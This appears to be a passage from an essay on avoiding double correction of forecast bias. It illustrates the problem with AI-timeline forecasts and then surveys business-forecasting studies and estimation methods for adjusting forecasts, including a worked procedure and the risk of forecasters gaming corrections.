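The group uses these grades in its forecasts. In April it noted that continuing at 65% of the scenario's pace would bring the Automated Coder in 2028, in line with Kokotajlo's median. A reader who knew only that *AI 2027* had been too fast might then push that median later. Mid-2028 was about 26 months away, and dividing by 0.65 would make that 40 months, or August 2029. This would correct for the scenario's speed a second time. In the later update, Kokotajlo moved his own forecast one month earlier to account for the scenario's grading.

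That update also changed what the group was forecasting. Its dates now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, without government limits. Later revisions will be comparable with the April ones only if the earlier forecasts made roughly the same assumption, and the group says its members had not been consistent about this.

### Subtracting the 13 years again

An analyst who noticed the researchers' 13-year revision might decide that predicted dates for advanced AI are 13 years too late and subtract 13 years from other forecasts. The table shows the result for the 2023 survey and for Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast. The last column instead shortens the time between each forecast and its predicted date by about 35%, the same proportion as the revision.

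| Forecast | Median | 13 years subtracted | Wait cut by 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in October 2023, HLMI | 2047 | 2034 | 2039 |
| Kokotajlo in April 2026, Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2015 | autumn 2027 |

The researchers had already moved from 2060 to 2047, so subtracting 13 years again assumes that the evidence justified a shift twice as large. We don't know when HLMI will arrive, but researchers gave a date of 2042 in the next survey. Subtracting another 13 years would have missed that date by eight years, leaving 2047 alone by five, and the proportional cut by three. This comparison tests how well each method predicts researchers' opinions, and the later survey could be just as wrong as the earlier one.

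Subtracting 13 years from Kokotajlo's forecast gives a date 11 years before he made it. Thirteen years was about a third of the wait researchers expected in 2022, but nearly six times the wait he expected in 2026.

The proportional cut gives a possible date, autumn 2027, but there is no good reason to believe it. It applies a change in researchers' opinions about every human task to a different person's forecast about software engineering. His group's best-tested predictions, those in *AI 2027*, had also been too fast. That record would support moving his forecast later, if it needed correcting at all, and he had already taken the record into account.

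## How to tell whether an adjustment is already in the forecast

Eli Lifland published both his model's date and his own, so anyone can see how much he adjusted it. Most forecasters publish only a final figure, so an analyst has to look for other evidence of an adjustment. Some kinds of evidence are much more reliable than others.

### Separate records

The best evidence is a record of the raw figure, the adjustment and the published figure for every forecast. The forecaster writes down the raw figure before making any allowance for past misses and then leaves it unchanged. Dividing the average adjustment by the average error of the raw figures gives the share of the bias that the forecaster has already corrected. British transport appraisers do something similar when they list the base cost, risk allowance and uplift in separate columns.

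Franses and Welz (2020) note in *Does More Expert Adjustment Associate with Less Accurate Professional Forecasts?* that economists seldom see both a forecaster's model forecast and the adjusted one. Companies are a better source of such records. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected 66,068 records from three manufacturers and a retailer. Each record contains the sales forecast from the company's software, the final forecast after planners had reviewed it, and the actual sales. The planners changed 19% of the software's forecasts overall, but 92% at a food manufacturer and 8% in one of the retailer's product groups.

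When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median signed error went from +9.8% of sales to −9.4%. The software's forecasts had been too low, but the planners raised them about twice as much as needed. When they lowered a forecast, the median error went from −14.0% to +2.2%, so the adjustment was only about 16% too large. These figures are rough, because medians don't subtract exactly. The planners were mostly allowing for events such as promotions, not correcting for past errors, but the same comparison would show what share of its own bias a group had already corrected.

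Even a separate record can mislead if the raw figure already includes an adjustment. Forecasters who have read about their misses may raise their first figure without meaning to. The recorded number also may not be a forecast. At the retailer, planners often recorded how much stock they wanted instead of how much they expected to sell. Goodwin (1996), in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions*, argues that such figures are decisions when a miss in one direction costs more than a miss in the other. A shop that loses more from empty shelves than from surplus stock will aim high on purpose, and an analyst who lowered its figure to correct for bias would leave it short of stock.

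### Random assignment

If there are no records, a researcher can run an experiment without waiting for the outcome. Everyone gets the same up-to-date facts, but only a randomly chosen half sees a table of the group's past misses. The difference between the two halves' average forecasts is the adjustment that the table caused. If the old bias is 12 points, and the half without the table averages 60 while the half with it averages 68, then a, the share of the old bias that the adjustment corrects, is 8/12, or 0.67.

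The experiment needs many forecasters. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points, two groups of 50 give a standard error of 0.25 for *a*, and two groups of 200 give about 0.13. Neither figure includes uncertainty about the old bias.

The main danger is that the supposedly uninformed half already knows the record. If both halves had already corrected for two-thirds of the bias, seeing the table might not change their forecasts. The researcher would then estimate a at zero and recommend a full uplift, which is the mistake the experiment should prevent. Recruiting people who have never heard of the misses avoids this, but they may respond differently from the experienced forecasters whose numbers need correcting.

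In *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts*, Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008) showed 86 business students 18 artificial series, described as share prices, with a forecast for each. They randomly assigned the students to two groups, telling one that software had produced the forecasts and the other that an expert had since adjusted them. The forecasts were identical, but students who thought an expert had adjusted them made smaller changes to the forecast ranges. Labelling a forecast as adjusted may therefore discourage some double correction, although the experiment did not test whether the students were correcting for the same thing twice.

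### Publicised and unpublicised quantities

An analyst who can't run an experiment can compare forecasts of quantities whose past misses became well known with forecasts of similar quantities whose misses didn't. Suppose a group's average error falls from 12 points to 4 on benchmarks with well-known misses and from 12 to 9 on the others. If the error on the first set would also have fallen to 9 without the publicity, the forecasters removed five of those nine points, so a, the share they removed, is about 0.56.

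This estimate will be too low if forecasters applied the lesson to the obscure benchmarks as well. It will be too high if the publicised misses attracted attention because they were unusually large. Part of an extreme miss is usually bad luck, so the next miss tends to be smaller even if forecasters have learned nothing. The best comparison is with equally large misses that nobody noticed, but these are hard to find.

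### Distance from a mechanical trend

A mechanical trend is a forecast made by a fixed rule, such as assuming that the average growth of the past three years will continue. The analyst chooses the rule before looking at the group's forecasts, then measures how far those forecasts were from the trend before and after the publicity. If they moved from 2 points below the trend to 6 points above it, they rose by 8 points relative to it. If the old bias was 12 points, that suggests an absorbed share of 8/12, or 0.67.

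The trend starts from the latest figure, so a higher starting point won't look like an allowance for past misses. But a forecaster's response to other news can. Ajeya Cotra put her time-horizon forecast above the trend because progress seemed to be speeding up, and an analyst using this method could have read that as a correction for past misses. The result also depends on the rule used to draw the trend, since a forecast can be above a five-year trend and below a one-year trend.

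Franses and Welz tried to recover hidden adjustments without choosing a trend. They used economic forecasts that forecasters update every month, and assumed that each was the sum of a model's figure and an adjustment, A. They also assumed that forecasters rerun the model only once a year. For the rest of the year, subtracting one month's forecast from the next removes the model's figure:

change in the published forecast = A(t) − A(t−1).

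They also assumed that each month's adjustment is a fraction ρ of the previous month's plus a random shock. The correlation between successive changes is then (ρ − 1)/2, so a correlation of −0.2 implies that 60% of an adjustment carries over to the next month. They estimated the size of the shocks for 11 American forecasters from 1996 to 2018. Larger shocks went with larger errors for nine of the 11 when forecasting economic growth, ten for inflation and seven for unemployment.

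This method is little help in finding an allowance for bias. If a forecaster adds the same half a point every month, subtracting one month's forecast from the next cancels it out, along with the model's figure. The monthly changes can show how much the adjustments vary, but not their average size. The method also counts a response to new economic data as an adjustment, which is a serious problem if forecasters update their models more than once a year.

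### Written rationales

When forecasters explain their numbers, the analyst can count how many mention past misses. Ideally, two people read each explanation independently, without seeing the forecast, and record whether the forecaster claims to have changed the number because of those misses.

Suppose 30 of 100 forecasters mention past underestimates, and their forecasts average 8 points higher than the rest. If adjusting for those underestimates explains the whole difference, it raised the group's average by 2.4 points, or a fifth of a 12-point bias. But people who cite past underestimates may already have expected fast progress, and others may adjust without saying so. The tournament participant who in 2022 called the MATH result a warning clearly knew about the bias, but didn't say how many points, if any, they had added to correct for it.

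Company records can also fail to show why a forecast was adjusted. Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had software in which planners could note their reasons, but the planners used it irregularly and couldn't explain their past adjustments from their notes. Asking forecasters for their number before and after making an allowance would be more useful than asking only for reasons, because it would record the allowance separately.

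### Errors before and after the publicity

Often the analyst has only the forecasts and their outcomes. If the old bias still applies to the raw forecasts, the error that remains after the publicity is 1 − a times the old one. Rearranging gives

a = 1 − (mean error after)/(mean error before).

Take ten questions from each period, with mean errors of 12 points before and 4 points after. The estimate is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 10, each mean has a standard error of 10/√10, or 3.16. Writing B and A for the means before and after, and s for their standard errors, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

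(1/B) × √(s²(A) + (A/B)² × s²(B)) = (1/12) × √(10 + 10/9) = 0.28.

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.12 to 1.21. The approximation is poor when the earlier mean is uncertain, and a more exact calculation (Fieller's method) gives −0.10 to 1.19. The forecasters may have made almost no adjustment, a complete one or one slightly too large. Twenty resolved questions are more than many groups have, but they aren't enough to determine whether the next forecast needs a full uplift or none.

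Adding questions helps mainly if they come from after the publicity. The standard error falls to 0.16 with 10 questions before and 40 after, but is still 0.27 with 40 before and 10 after. These figures also assume that the errors are independent, which is probably false for AI benchmarks because one new model can raise many scores at once. If the errors within each period have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error in the original example nearly doubles, to 0.53.

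Even a precise estimate can be wrong, because errors can shrink even when forecasters have made no allowance for their bias. This can happen when the next forecast starts from a higher value. Suppose a benchmark score is 20 and forecasters expect a gain of 10, but a breakthrough takes it to 42, for an error of 12. They start the next forecast from 42 and again expect a gain of 10, and the score reaches 56. The error is now 4 and the formula gives 0.67, although the forecasters only updated their starting point. Comparing the expected gains, which were 10 in both periods, would reveal this.

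The participants may also have changed. If half the group misses by an average of 20 points and the other half by 4, the group's bias is 12. If the less accurate half drops out, the bias falls to 4 even though no individual forecaster's bias has changed. The analyst can avoid this by including only people who forecast in both periods.

Benchmarks near their ceiling also make forecasters seem to have corrected a bias when they haven't. If the forecast is 60% and the result is 72%, the error is 12 points, and the actual odds of a right answer are 1.7 times the forecast odds. If forecasters underestimate the odds by the same factor when they predict 92%, the result will be about 95%. The error falls to about 3 points and the formula gives an absorbed share of 0.74, although the bias in the odds hasn't changed. Calculating both means in log-odds, as for MATH and MMLU, largely avoids this problem.

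A real change in the pace of progress is the hardest confound to remove, because it can look like an adjustment or hide one. Solar forecasts improved when installations stopped growing, though the forecasting method seemed much the same. Faster progress can hide a real adjustment. If the bias in the raw forecasts rises from 12 to 20 and the forecasters add 8, their published error is still 12, so the formula gives zero. A comparison with unpublicised quantities helps only if the pace changed equally for both.

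### Corrections tested on company forecasts

Business researchers often use a more flexible correction than adding the average miss. Theil's method, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, fits a line to past forecasts and their outcomes, then uses it to correct the next forecast:

corrected forecast = α + β × forecast.

Adding the average miss is the special case in which β is 1. Theil's method can also correct forecasts that are too low when small and too high when large. With α = 30 and β = 0.8, it raises a forecast of 80 to 94 and lowers one of 200 to 190. But it is just as vulnerable to double correction. If the forecasters have already learned to publish 94 instead of 80, the formula raises their 94 to 105.

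*Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) warns against "correcting for biases that no longer apply". In an experiment, 100 people extrapolated stable and changing series with different amounts of noise. Correcting their forecasts with Theil's method seriously reduced accuracy on some series, but a version that gave recent observations more weight never made the forecasts significantly worse.

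Giving recent errors more weight removes the old bias only gradually. Suppose a group had four errors of 20 before the publicity and has had two of 4 since. The plain average is 14.7. Halving the weight with each step back in time reduces the average to 7.8, which is still nearly twice the current bias. An analyst who knows when forecasters learned of the misses can do better by dropping the four old errors.

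Another possible safeguard is to correct only when a statistical test finds a bias. *Debiasing forecasts* examined the standard test of unbiasedness and concluded that always correcting is usually better, even when the test's assumptions hold. A test on a small sample will miss many real biases. But the standard test assumes that the bias is steady, which is a poor description of forecasters who are studying their own record.

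When the bias changes, testing for it before correcting seems to limit the damage. Croushore tried correcting forecasts of American corporate profits only when a test designed for unstable biases found a bias. In one version, he measured past errors against the last figures published before statisticians redefined the data. Correcting every forecast by the average error of the previous five years increased the typical error by 23%. Correcting only when the test found a bias reduced that increase to 11%. Halving those corrections as well reduced it to 3%, which was still no better than leaving the forecasts alone.

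Whether a forecast appears biased can also depend on the test. In *Testing for and Estimating Arbitrarily Time-varying Forecast Bias*, Ericsson studied American government agencies' forecasts of federal debt from 1984 to 2012. Standard tests mostly detected no bias, but a method that allows the bias to change over time detected large biases, particularly at turning points in the economy.

Another remedy, considered in Goodwin's *Correct or combine?* (2000), is to combine the human forecast with a statistical one. This avoids correcting for the same past error twice, but it can partly undo a correct adjustment. If the statistical forecast is 80 and a forecaster has rightly raised it to 94, averaging the two gives 87, which removes half the adjustment.

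Fildes and colleagues tested both approaches on their company data. For the combination, they averaged the software's forecast and the planners' final forecast, which keeps half of every adjustment. For the correction, they used roughly the earliest 80% of the records to estimate weights for the software's forecast and the planners' adjustment, separately for upward and downward adjustments. The table gives average absolute errors on the remaining records, as a percentage of sales, after removing the most extreme errors.

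| Adjustment by planners | Software's forecast | Planners' forecast | Half the adjustment | Fitted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Halving the adjustments helped where the planners had raised forecasts too far and hurt where they had rightly lowered them. The manufacturers' downward adjustments already had nearly the right weight, so even the fitted correction could improve them only a little. Much of the damage from halving in that row came from a few very large errors. On median errors, halving looked slightly better than leaving the planners' forecasts alone. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues also report in the published version of the study (2009) that upward adjustments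 were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction.

The researchers fitted these corrections to thousands of records that showed both the software's forecast and how the planners had adjusted it. They could therefore change the weight on the planners' adjustment instead of adding a second adjustment to an unexplained total. An outside analyst usually lacks such records.

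Double counting can also arise when an expert adjusts a model for something it leaves out. *Adjustment of forecasts with model consistent expectations* (1996) argues that many casual adjustments double count in this way, and applies a remedy to forecasts of the cost of offshore oil facilities. The expert should first work out what the model already implies about the missing factor. Suppose a cost model includes the oil price but not how busy contractors are. Contractors are usually busy when oil is expensive, so at today's high price the model may already include 10% for their higher charges. If it does, an expert who expects those charges to add 15% should add only 5 percentage points.

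People may keep adjusting forecasts even after being shown that their adjustments do harm. Önkal and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which graduate students received good statistical sales forecasts and could change them. The students earned money for accuracy, and a screen compared their earnings with what they would have earned by accepting every forecast. They kept making changes, which reduced their earnings. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly improved the forecasts by averaging them with the actual outcomes. The students made fewer changes but still made the forecasts worse. An analyst therefore can't assume that a is high just because forecasters have seen clear feedback.

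### A procedure for correcting a forecast

A correction is safest when applied to the earliest figure that contains no allowance. Suppose a group's raw forecast is 52, its published forecast is 60, and its raw forecasts are usually 12 too low. The analyst should add 12 to the 52, which gives 64.

If the raw forecast isn't available, the analyst should measure the bias of published forecasts, using only those made since the publicity. Suppose that in the earlier example ten such forecasts have been 4 points too low on average. Adding 4 to the published 60 again gives 64. The analyst doesn't have to estimate *a*, because the recent errors already reflect whatever allowance the forecasters make. The analyst needs *a* only if none of these forecasts has an outcome yet, and must then apply the partial-correction formula to the old bias.

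The next step is to shrink the correction, because an average error of 4 with a standard error of 3.16 could be mostly noise. Subtracting the squared standard error from the squared average error leaves 16 − 10 = 6, so the correction shrinks to 6/16 of 4, or 1.5 points, and the corrected forecast is 61.5. When there are too few errors for this calculation, adding half the average error is a reasonable default, though even half was often too much in Croushore's tests.

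When a is unknown, the range around the forecast should also be wider. Suppose there are no recent errors to check, the old bias was 12, and a is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Adding 6 leaves an uncertain bias with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. For a single question whose outcome already varies by 10, this widens an 80% range only from ±12.8 to ±13.6. For an average over ten independent questions, the range widens much more, from ±4.1 to ±6.0, because averaging reduces the random errors but not the shared bias.

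The analyst should publish the original forecast next to the corrected one and state which errors the correction is based on. Otherwise the next reader may see 61.5, remember that this group's forecasts are usually too low, and raise it again. In their second experiment, Önkal and colleagues found that showing the original forecast and explaining the adjustment affected how often and how much people changed the adjusted forecast further. In *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, Harvey (2005) likewise advises forecasters to keep records that let them check their past adjustments.

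Finally, the correction should stop when recent errors no longer have a consistent sign. A simple rule is to stop once at least three of the last eight published forecasts, measured before the analyst's correction, have missed in the direction opposite to the original bias. If the bias were still 12 points and individual errors varied independently by 10, the chance of stopping by mistake at any one check would be about 5%. If the bias had disappeared, the chance of stopping would be about 86%. The rule is less decisive when a bias of 4 points remains, but stopping too early then also does less harm.

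### If forecasters respond to the correction

Fildes and colleagues warn that company forecasters who know their figures will be corrected automatically might distort them to pre-empt the correction, or put less effort into them. They did not test either possibility, but the worry is reasonable, because advisers in the jar-of-coins experiments exaggerated to offset an expected discount.

Using only recent errors won't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose bridges cost £100m each, and a sponsor wants reviewers to see a figure of £90m. The sponsor submits £90m for the first bridge, which turns out to be £10m too low. The analyst adds £10m to the next estimate, so the sponsor submits £80m and reviewers again see £90m. That submission is £20m too low, and if the analyst adds £20m next time, the sponsor can submit £70m. If this continues, each correction will match the previous error,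 but the corrected figure will stay at £90m.

The best defence depends on what the forecaster wants. If the forecaster wants a good forecasting record, the organiser can score the submitted number, not the corrected one, so that shading the forecast lowers the score. This suits tournaments and expert surveys. A sponsor who wants approval for a bridge may accept a poor score, so reviewers need an estimate that the sponsor can't influence, such as the cost per metre of similar completed bridges.

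An organiser can also measure how forecasters respond to an expected correction by telling a random half of them that an analyst will correct their numbers, and the other half that their numbers will stand. If the half expecting a correction submits forecasts that average 5 points lower, the expectation has caused 5 points of new bias, and the analyst would have to add those points back for that half only.
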